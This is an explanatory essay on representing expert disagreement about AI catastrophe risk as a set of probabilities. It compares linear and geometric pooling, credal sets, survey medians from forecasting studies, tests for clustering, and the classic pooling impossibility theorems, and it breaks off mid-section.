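# Representing expert disagreement about AI risk as a set of probabilities

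## What does it mean to represent expert disagreement as a set of probabilities?

Researchers and forecasters often state the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) as a probability, and their probabilities differ widely. People who use these estimates, such as officials setting a ministry's budget for AI safety, usually want a single number, and they commonly get one by averaging. In a smaller literature on imprecise probability, philosophers and statisticians instead represent the group's opinion as the whole set of the experts' probabilities, without choosing one as correct.

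### Credences and ways to pool them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. A person's credences have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 20% to a catastrophe has to give 80% to there being none, and cannot think a catastrophe by 2050 more probable than one by 2100. A probability function represents all of a person's credences together. It assigns each claim a number between 0 and 1, assigns 1 to whatever is certain, and assigns "X or Y" the sum of the numbers for X and Y whenever the two cannot both be true. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, assume for most of their survey that each expert has exactly one such function and that all the experts have opinions on the same claims. This is a fairly strong assumption, which they call an idealisation.

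Opinion pooling is any rule that turns several people's probabilities into one group opinion. The most familiar rule is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. Each expert gets a weight, the weights add up to one, and the pool is the sum of each expert's probability multiplied by their weight. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists put the probability that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give 50%. If the third does not work on polio directly, one might cut her weight to a fifth and give the others two fifths each, which lowers the pool to 46%.

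The geometric pool multiplies experts' probabilities, whereas the linear pool adds them. For example, a sceptic might put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a concerned expert might put it at 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these figures for groups of "skeptical" and "concerned" participants in a structured debate it ran in April and May 2023.

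With equal weights, the linear pool of the two credences in catastrophe is 10.06%. To get the geometric pool, we first multiply those credences and take the square root, √(0.0012 × 0.20) ≈ 0.0155. The same calculation for the credences in no catastrophe gives √(0.9988 × 0.80) ≈ 0.8939. These results sum to about 0.909 rather than 1, so we divide each by their sum, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1.7%. For a single yes-or-no event, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result more quickly.

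| | Catastrophe by 2100 | No catastrophe | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 99.88% | 1 to 832 |
| Concerned expert | 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10.06% | 89.94% | 1 to 9 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 1.7% | 98.3% | 1 to 58 |

Both pools weight the experts equally, yet their results differ about sixfold. The linear pool is the midpoint in percentage points, while the geometric pool is the midpoint in ratios, so its odds of 1 to 58 are about fourteen times the sceptic's and about a fourteenth of the concerned expert's. A linear pool would match the geometric pool's 1.7% only if the sceptic had about 92% of the weight. A reader given only the average therefore can't tell how much of it comes from the experts and how much from the formula.

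The geometric figure also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities before pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both give a dry day a 50% chance but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their probabilities over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the dry day at 50%, but pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises it slightly above 50%, even though neither person thought it was that likely. Similarly, splitting "catastrophe" into extinction and lesser disasters could change the 1.7% figure, even if neither expert changed her total probability of catastrophe.

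### The set and its bounds

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent a state of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each function is one member's complete opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the person or group believes.

There are two obvious ways to make such a committee out of a panel of experts. The plain set of opinions contains only the experts' own probability functions, so in the example it has two members, one at 0.12% and one at 20%. The convex hull adds every weighted average of them, including the equal-weight average at 10.06% and the one that gives the sceptic 92% of the weight, so the credences in catastrophe fill the interval from 0.12% to 20%.

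The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (If an infinite set approaches a smallest or largest value without reaching it, the bound is that limit.) Here the lower probability of catastrophe is 0.12% and the upper is 20%. Since no member puts catastrophe above 20%, none puts its absence below 80%. Subtracting the lower probability from 100% in the same way gives an upper probability of 99.88% for no catastrophe.

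These intervals contain less information than the credal set. The plain set and the convex hull have the same bounds, although the first has two members and the second infinitely many. Intervals also lose the connections between claims. Suppose the interval for a catastrophe by 2050 overlaps the interval for one by 2100. Every function in the set still makes a catastrophe by 2100 at least as probable as one by 2050, but the two intervals don't show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses the difference between the intervals and the set because some apparent paradoxes about imprecise opinions arise only when one looks at the intervals and ignores the functions.

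### Why the set is not a distribution over probabilities

The interval from 0.12% to 20% is a credal set, which contains a range of probabilities without assigning weights to them, not even equal ones. So it doesn't imply that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends, or that all values are equally likely. Either claim would require a probability distribution over the probabilities, which assigns a weight to each one.

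The difference matters because adding weights to the set produces a single probability again. If each probability function p in the set has a weight μ(p), and the weights add up to one, the overall probability of an event X is the sum of μ(p) × p(X) over the set. Putting half the weight on each expert gives 10.06%, and putting nine tenths on the sceptic gives about 2.1%. Spreading the weight evenly over the whole interval also gives 10.06%. Each of these calculations is equivalent to a linear pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who uses the resulting number to make decisions has no real imprecision left.

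Elkin and Pettigrew mention that the convex hull could be interpreted as expressing uncertainty about which linear pool is correct, combined with a principle of indifference among the candidates. That interpretation looks unstable. If indifference means equal weights, the result is 10.06% again, and the set has added nothing. Keeping the set means not weighting its members, so someone who thinks the sceptic is three times as credible as the concerned expert cannot use it to represent that opinion. Some richer models add a measure of reliability or a privileged best guess to a credal set, but they are more complicated.

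An old objection to using sets of probabilities is that if a single number is too precise, so is a set with exact edges. The edges may be uncertain too, which would call for a set of sets, and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson has argued for avoiding this regress by keeping to one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic answer that a model should be as complicated as its job requires and no more. The objection has less force than usual when the set comes from a panel of experts, since the edges at 0.12% and 20% are the numbers the experts gave. It regains force if one doubts that an expert who writes down 0.12% holds an opinion that exact.

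### An unknown opinion or an indeterminate one

People use sets of probabilities to mean different things. The philosopher Isaac Levi spent much of his career on this confusion. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) traces his complaint about it back to 1974, and his *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities* (2000) still distinguishes imprecision from indeterminacy.

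On one reading, the true opinion is a precise number that nobody can state exactly, and the set contains the candidates. For a panel of experts, this would mean that a correct weighting of the sceptic and the concerned expert exists but we don't know it, so it makes sense to try every weighting. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Elkin and Pettigrew describe starting from one compromise between the experts, updating it on some data, then repeating this from every other compromise. If the data strongly support a hypothesis each time, the choice of weights did not matter.

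On the other reading, the opinion itself is indeterminate, so even a perfectly self-aware person with unlimited time to reflect would have no single credence to report. Levi thought this was the interesting case. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave this family of models its name, made the same distinction.

The two readings differ on which choices are reasonable. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard illustration, an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences if the bettor simply maximises expected winnings. The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires blue to be more probable than red, since yellow wins under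 either bet. Katie Steele argues that a set can make sense of this pattern only on the indeterminate reading, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts. If the bettor had a precise opinion and merely could not state it, some member of the set would have to fit all her choices, and none does.

The view that a set of probabilities contains one true but unknown number is harder to defend for groups than for individuals. A person may well have a credence that she can't put into words. But if a sceptic's probability is 0.12% and a concerned expert's is 20%, it is much less clear what fact would make 6%, say, their true but unknown collective opinion. An analyst can still run the calculation for every weighting of the experts to check the results, without believing that a correct weighting exists.

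### Three uses of a set

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, repeat the philosopher Carl Wagner's list of five purposes for a group opinion. For expert disagreement about AI, these reduce to three. A pooled opinion may be used to report what a group thinks to a journalist or a parliament. It may give people who disagree a common starting point for investigating or deciding something together. Or it may be one person's own credence after she has heard the experts, whether she is an outsider or one of them.

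An argument for pooling in a certain way for one of these purposes need not carry over to another. Elkin and Pettigrew give a good example. A theorem of Pettigrew's concerns group opinions that consist of a single probability function. On standard measures of accuracy, if that function is not a linear pool of the members' functions, under some choice of weights, then there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. That is a serious embarrassment for a report, because a spokesman would be attributing to the group an opinion that everyone in it would trade for the same other one. It hardly matters for a person forming her own credence. Her new opinion is hers, and the experts don't have to be able to stand behind it. (The theorem does not choose between 10.06% and 1.7%, by the way. On a single yes-or-no question both are weighted averages of the two experts.)

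In their contrasting example, the head of an intelligence agency has seen every report, and each officer has seen only some. If they all started from the same opinions, the agency can act on the head's credence alone, but that number would be a bad summary of opinion in the agency. Anyone who argues for a credal set therefore has to say what it is for. Defending it as an honest report doesn't settle whether the reader of that report should end up with an imprecise credence herself.

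### Consensus before and after inquiry

Of the three uses, Levi cared most about common ground. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, Levi (1985) observed that "consensus" can mean either the background of shared agreements from which the parties begin an inquiry or the conclusion they have reached by the end, if the inquiry went well.

The difference between the two kinds of consensus is easy to see with ordinary beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a bridge is safe can suspend judgment on that question, keep what they both accept about steel and traffic, and take measurements. Their shared starting point assumes less than either of them believed before, and it doesn't presuppose that either is wrong. If the measurements settle the question, they reach the other kind of consensus, an agreement based on what they found.

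A credence of 20% is not true or false in the way that a belief about a bridge is, so suspending judgment between probabilities needs its own explanation. Levi's proposal, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain it, is based on how people use probabilities to calculate the expected value of their options. Suspending judgment between two probability functions means ruling out neither for that purpose. The sceptic and the concerned expert can agree that nobody should calculate with a probability below 0.12% or above 20%. They leave open which probability within those bounds to use, and the credal set represents how far they agree.

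A precise average does not give the experts common ground. If both move to 10.06%, they adopt a number that each had previously rejected, without any new evidence for it. Levi classed such a move with voting and bargaining, as a resolution reached through a social process. He thought that a reasoned change of mind has to pass through the weaker position first. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, he argued that people need indeterminate probabilities to defend a change in their prior probabilities without begging the question.

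The argument is good, but only under certain conditions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, who side with Levi, admit that a group may also adopt a precise pool as a working compromise, and that the weaker consensus is useful only if it is strong enough for the group's purposes. An interval from 0.12% to 20% may be too weak for a ministry that must soon sign a budget. Levi also did not think that disagreement alone obliges anyone to open her mind. The parties need a good reason to investigate together. Without one, a sceptic who hears 20% may think it mistaken and stay at 0.12%.

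## How far apart are published estimates of AI catastrophe, and do they form two clusters?

The figures of 0.12% and 20% are group medians from a study whose organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so they are a poor guide to the overall distribution of expert opinion. That distribution matters when building a credal set, because if experts fall into a low camp and a high camp, the convex hull includes probabilities between the two that nobody gave.

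The widest range comes from public statements of p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives examples from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These people did not all answer the same question. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating it. People also have more reason to repeat striking numbers, so a list like this doesn't show how many people hold each view.

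### The main surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants and offered incentives both for accuracy and for persuading others. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

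AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, used a much larger sample. It invited about 20,000 people to its third survey, published in 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of those who replied put the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers were.

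The running example comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute ran it as a follow-up to its tournament. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

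*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs on AI safety by asking how far they agreed with nine statements. It reports no probabilities of catastrophe.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Highest answer 100 billion times the lowest above zero |
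| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 3% | Mostly from about 0.1% to near certainty |
| AI Impacts, published 2024 | Thousands of AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | About 5% | Roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than 10% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
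| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned participants | Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | Agreement with nine statements | No probability | No probability |

These figures are too old to quote as current expert opinion. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, the collaboration began just after GPT-4's, and AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026. The figures are still useful for studying how such estimates are distributed.

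### Two versions of the same pair

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the estimates of the collaboration's two groups as 0.1% and 25%, rather than 0.12% and 20%. The groups then differ by a factor of 250 rather than 167.

The medians in the original report were 0.10% and 25% at the start of the project and 0.12% and 20% at the end. Lohn quotes the starting values. He describes the outcome in places as extinction, but the question also included an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

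| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The final pair is the better one to use because it reflects what people thought after weeks of work. But the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them citing how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer to one of the best near-term questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

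### How far apart individuals are

The medians do not show how close the nearest members of the two groups were. At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2% and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4%. Each estimate was much closer to the other than to its own group's median, in both percentage points and ratios.

They also don't show how much the sceptics disagreed among themselves. The highest sceptical estimate was 20,000 times the lowest, while the highest concerned estimate was only 23 times the lowest. In percentage points, the concerned participants disagreed more. Their estimates spanned more than fifty points, while the sceptics' were all within two points of each other. Which group was more united therefore depends on whether estimates are compared by ratio or by percentage-point difference.

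If the running example used all 22 people instead of the two medians, its credal set would have bounds of 0.0001% and 55%. The average would change little, from 10.06% to 12.1% with an equal-weight linear pool. Using medians makes the example easier to follow but leaves out most of the range.

Individuals in the tournament differed even more. Some superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and the rest gave estimates spanning eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty. An exactly even spread over that range would have a median of √(0.1% × 100%), or 3.2%, close to their actual median of 3%. The AI experts' estimates therefore look more like a continuum than two clusters.

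### Tests for clusters

Statisticians have two standard ways to check an impression like that. A mixture model treats the answers as draws from several groups, each with its own average and spread. For two groups, the density of answers at a value x is

f(x) = w·g₁(x) + (1 − w)·g₂(x),

where g₁ and g₂ are the groups' own distributions, often bell curves, and w is the share of people in group one. A computer searches for the weight, averages and spreads that make the observed answers most probable. The analyst then does the same with a single group and asks whether the second one improves the fit by enough to justify the extra parameters.

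The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, doesn't assume that the answers follow bell curves. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. If the answers have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape. Its maximum is 0.25, which occurs when half of the answers are at one value and half at another. To judge whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, the analyst compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution.

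A mixture model can find two groups in data that have only one peak, so it can disagree with the dip test, which checks for more than one peak. For example, men and women differ in average height, but a chart of adults' heights usually has only one peak. Two bell curves of equal size and spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture model could detect the two groups in the height data, but the dip test would not.

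The medians of the collaboration's two groups are 2.2 orders of magnitude apart on a logarithmic scale, so under that rule each group would need a standard deviation below roughly 1.1 for the two to form separate peaks. If the sceptics' answers followed a bell curve on that scale, their range of 4.3 orders of magnitude would suggest a standard deviation of about 1.4. The concerned group's answers were much less spread out, so the rule doesn't strictly apply. There may well be a shallow dip between the groups, but 22 answers are too few to tell.

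Nobody seems to have published either test on estimates of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the anonymised data and code from the collaboration, so access is not the obstacle there. Until someone runs a test on a suitable sample, the claim that the estimates form two clusters is based on how they look.

### Why the shape depends on the axis

How they look depends heavily on the axis. Suppose 1,000 people estimate the risk. Half of them spread their answers evenly between 0 and 0.24%, and the other half evenly between 0 and 40%. The two halves then have medians of 0.12% and 20%. (These people are invented, and real answers would be less tidy.)

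| Estimate, in equal steps of percentage points | People | Estimate, in equal steps of ratio | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 625 | Below 0.001% | 2 |
| 10% to 20% | 125 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 19 |
| 20% to 30% | 125 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 189 |
| 30% to 40% | 125 | 0.1% to 1% | 303 |
| | | 1% to 10% | 112 |
| | | 10% to 100% | 375 |

The answers have one peak near zero and a long flat tail when plotted in percentage points, but two peaks, with a valley between 1% and 10%, when plotted on a logarithmic scale. This difference doesn't come from where the bins fall. Switching to logarithms multiplies the density at each value x by a factor proportional to x, which shrinks the peak near zero and lifts the tail. The dip test also depends on the scale, because stretching the axis changes where the cumulative curve gets steeper. With a sample this large, it would reject a single peak on the logarithmic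 scale but find no evidence against one on the percentage scale.

Whether a linear or logarithmic scale is better depends on the purpose. If the harm of a catastrophe is fixed, expected harm is proportional to probability, so equal steps in percentage points are equal steps in expected harm. Evidence, however, multiplies the odds, so to move from the sceptic's odds of 1 to 832 to the concerned expert's 1 to 4, a person would need evidence about 208 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Log odds are therefore the better scale for comparing how experts read the evidence, and for small probabilities they are nearly the same as log probabilities. A claim that expert opinion forms two clusters is incomplete unless the scale is stated.

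### Gaps that recruitment creates

The choice of participants can create two clusters in a population that has none. For example, a large group's estimates might be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, much as those of the tournament's AI experts were. A third would be below 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. If a study invited only people from the lowest and highest thirds, the two groups would have medians of about 0.32% and 32%, a hundredfold difference. A test for clusters would find two, but only because the study excluded the middle third.

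Rosenberg and colleagues recruited for the adversarial collaboration in much this way. They chose sceptics who had given AI extinction a chance of less than 1% in the tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, made the first recommendations for the concerned group. This design suited the study's aim of finding out why people disagree, but it can't show whether many experts hold views in the middle. If anything, given the thresholds, it is surprising that the groups came as close as 3% and 4% in their first forecasts.

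The tournament is fairer evidence, because its organisers sorted people by background and not by opinion. The medians of superforecasters and AI experts differed only about eightfold, and their individual answers overlapped a great deal. But background is still connected to opinion. People who think extinction from AI is absurd rarely become specialists in it, so comparing specialists with other people exaggerates any split in the wider population. A convincing test would put the same question to a single sample drawn without regard to opinion.

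### Field's two viewpoints

Field's survey comes closer to a single sample, and its abstract states that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints": AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes beyond the data when it describes these as two polarised camps of experts, one with a low p(doom) and the other with a high one.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Field then drew a network linking any two statements whose answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. Three statements were linked: that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Two others were also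 linked: that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The clusters consist of statements, not people. Field's respondents could be spread evenly between the two viewpoints and still produce the same network, just as height and weight correlate without people falling into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Some of the links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

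The published standard deviations allow a rough check for polarisation. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the mean was 3.13 and the standard deviation 1.19. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half of the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they had used all five answers equally often. All nine statements had standard deviations below both figures. This rules out a division into two extreme camps but not a milder one, because a sample split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" would have a standard deviation of only 1.

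Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the same statement, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came through the same fellowship that supported the survey. People who see AI as a tool may well also give catastrophe a low probability, but Field's results cannot show whether they do, or whether the probabilities would form two groups.

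### What else is in the spread

Published estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. In the tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe four times the probability of extinction, so reporting the two as the same can make people who agree appear to differ fourfold. Some questions are also conditional. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked for the chance of an extremely bad outcome if high-level machine intelligence is built. Someone who answers 5%, and thinks there is a 50% chance of building it this century, may put the overall risk by 2100 at 2.5%.

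Everyone in the collaboration answered the same question with the same definition, so none of this explains the gap between its two groups. Both groups also thought it likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the size of their disagreement depended on which outcome and date they were asked about.

| Question put to both groups in 2023 | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
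|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The last question covered extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. It both extended the period and broadened the outcome, so either change could explain the near-agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute at least some of it to timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. A credal set for "AI risk" would be very wide or fairly narrow depending on which of these questions it covered.

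Dates had a similar effect in the tournament. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for AI experts, a ratio of 200. For 2050 they were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of 37, and for 2100 the ratio was 8. Between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts, however, the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Someone could therefore cite the ratios to argue that the groups disagree less about the distant future, or the percentage-point gaps to argue that they disagree more.

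Estimates of zero can create an artificial cluster on a logarithmic chart. Field writes that LeCun believes the probability to be "effectively zero", but cites a post that Field lists as "P(doom) < 1%". *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his figure as 0%. These three figures are nearly the same on a percentage scale, but on a logarithmic scale a value just under 1% is an ordinary sceptical estimate and zero cannot be plotted. An analyst who wants to include the superforecasters' zeros has to replace them with a tiny number, and choosing one in a quadrillion would put those forecasters in a separate cluster at the far left. Rounding also creates small peaks, because people prefer answers such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

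The form of the question may matter more than any of this. The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public. When they asked for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. These answers differ by a factor of 1.5 million, about 9,000 times the ratio between the sceptics' and the concerned group's medians. The organisers introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the examples may have affected the answers as much as the format did. Professional forecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so the form of the question would presumably affect their answers less. Even so, an expert who has never had to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million may give an answer that would differ by several orders of magnitude if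 the question were asked in another form.

Lohn suspects that some experts say "probability" when they mean the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. Two experts who assess that evidence the same way could then publish very different numbers, and a credal set built from those numbers would represent them as disagreeing when they don't.

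## Can a set meet conditions that no average can meet?

Since the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have compared pooling rules by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and proving which rules meet them. Most of the conditions seem harmless, but no average that gives weight to more than one expert meets them all. Stewart and Ojea Quintana attribute this to the assumption that a group's opinion has to be a single probability function. They prove that the convex hull of the experts' opinions meets nearly all of the conditions, and that the plain set of opinions meets slightly more.

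### The conditions

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the experts' probability functions and F the pooling rule, so F(p₁, …, pₙ) is the group's opinion. U(p) is p after updating on some evidence, and R(p) is p restricted to a smaller family of events.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Event-by-event dependence | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | There is a function G such that F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = G(p₁(A), …, pₙ(A)) for every event A |
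| Marginalisation | Dropping some questions before pooling leaves the answers to the others unchanged | F(R(p₁), …, R(pₙ)) = R(F(p₁, …, pₙ)) |
| Zero preservation | If every expert gives an event no chance, so does the pool | If pᵢ(A) = 0 for every i, then F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = 0 |
| Unanimity | If the experts agree about everything, the pool agrees with them | If every pᵢ is the same function p, then F(p₁, …, pₙ) = p |
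| External Bayesianity | Updating and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating | F(U(p₁), …, U(pₙ)) = U(F(p₁, …, pₙ)) |
| Independence preservation | If every expert thinks that B has no bearing on A, so does the pool | If pᵢ(A given B) = pᵢ(A) for every i, then the pool's probability of A given B equals its probability of A |

The first condition has a weaker version in which G can differ between events, so a group could use one formula for wars and another for epidemics. The statistician Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that this version is equivalent to marginalisation. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's Proposition 1 extends the equivalence to rules that return sets.

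External Bayesianity represents evidence by a likelihood function λ, which assigns each possibility ω a number λ(ω) measuring how strongly one would expect the evidence if ω were true. To update, an expert multiplies her probability for each possibility by λ(ω) and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The experts may start from different probabilities, but they must all use the same λ. This is a real limitation for AI risk, because a sceptic and a concerned expert may well disagree about what a new result in AI shows.

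### Why no average meets them all

McConway and, in separate work of the same year, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner proved that only linear pools satisfy event-by-event dependence, provided that there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities. The main step is short. Suppose the possibilities are extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither. If expert i gives probability aᵢ to extinction and bᵢ to the lesser catastrophe, she gives aᵢ + bᵢ to one or the other. The pool's probabilities have to add up in the same way, so

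G(a₁ + b₁, …, aₙ + bₙ) = G(a₁, …, aₙ) + G(b₁, …, bₙ).

The only functions that do this without ever going negative are weighted sums. The pool must give probability 1 to whatever is certain, so the weights add up to 1 and the result is a linear pool. McConway also showed that the weaker version of the condition, combined with zero preservation, yields a linear pool. Without zero preservation, a rule could ignore the experts and always return the same function.

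Linear pools then fail both of the remaining tests. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one expert has all the weight. Lehrer and Wagner's results of 1983 imply the same about independence preservation. (The next section works through an example of independence being lost.)

Geometric pools handle new evidence better. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that they are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. But they do not satisfy event-by-event dependence or marginalisation, because rescaling makes each pooled probability depend on how the experts divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes. If the sceptic split her 0.12% into 0.01% for extinction and 0.11% for a lesser catastrophe, and the concerned expert split his 20% into 15% and 5%, the geometric pool's probability of catastrophe would fall from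 1.7% to 1.2%.

The theorem does not apply to a single yes-or-no question. If the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the geometric pool depends only on the experts' probabilities of catastrophe, and it is an average that meets every condition in the table. The conflict arises when the same rule has to give consistent answers for several outcomes or several dates.

A multiplicative pool is a third option. It multiplies the experts' functions together without taking a root, multiplies the result by a fixed "calibrating" function, and rescales. If the calibrating function treats catastrophe and no catastrophe equally, the experts' odds of 1 to 832 and 1 to 4 multiply to about 1 to 3,300, so the pool is 0.03%, lower than either expert's estimate. Such pools also fail unanimity, since two experts who both say 20% get a pool of 5.9%.

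Multiplicative pools also count shared evidence once per expert. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by four, the pool's odds rise sixteenfold, whereas updating the pool directly raises them fourfold. Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless list multiplicative pools as externally Bayesian, because they define the condition only for events that everyone learns with certainty. For such an event, λ is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it, so multiplying by λ twice has the same effect as multiplying once.

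### Averaging before or after the evidence

Suppose both experts in the running example see the same evidence and agree that it is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The sceptic's probability of catastrophe rises from 0.12% to 0.48%, and the concerned expert's rises from 20% to 50%.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 30.9% | 25.2% |
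| Geometric pool, equal weights | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Convex hull | 0.48% to 50% | 0.48% to 50% |

The linear pool gives two answers to what seems to be one question, depending on whether one averages the opinions before or after updating on the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company that is liable for an injury if its board's collective credence that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. With these numbers and a threshold of 30%, the company's liability would depend on which order the court used.

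In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana collect other reasons to want the order not to matter. Madansky argued that a group with common interests would then look to outsiders like one person who updates by Bayes' rule. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak argue that a group whose opinions change in any other way is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets, made at different times, that together guarantee it a loss. Dietrich and List worry about manipulation. An adviser who wanted a larger safety budget could gain almost six percentage points, without saying anything false, by releasing the evidence only after the ministry had averaged.

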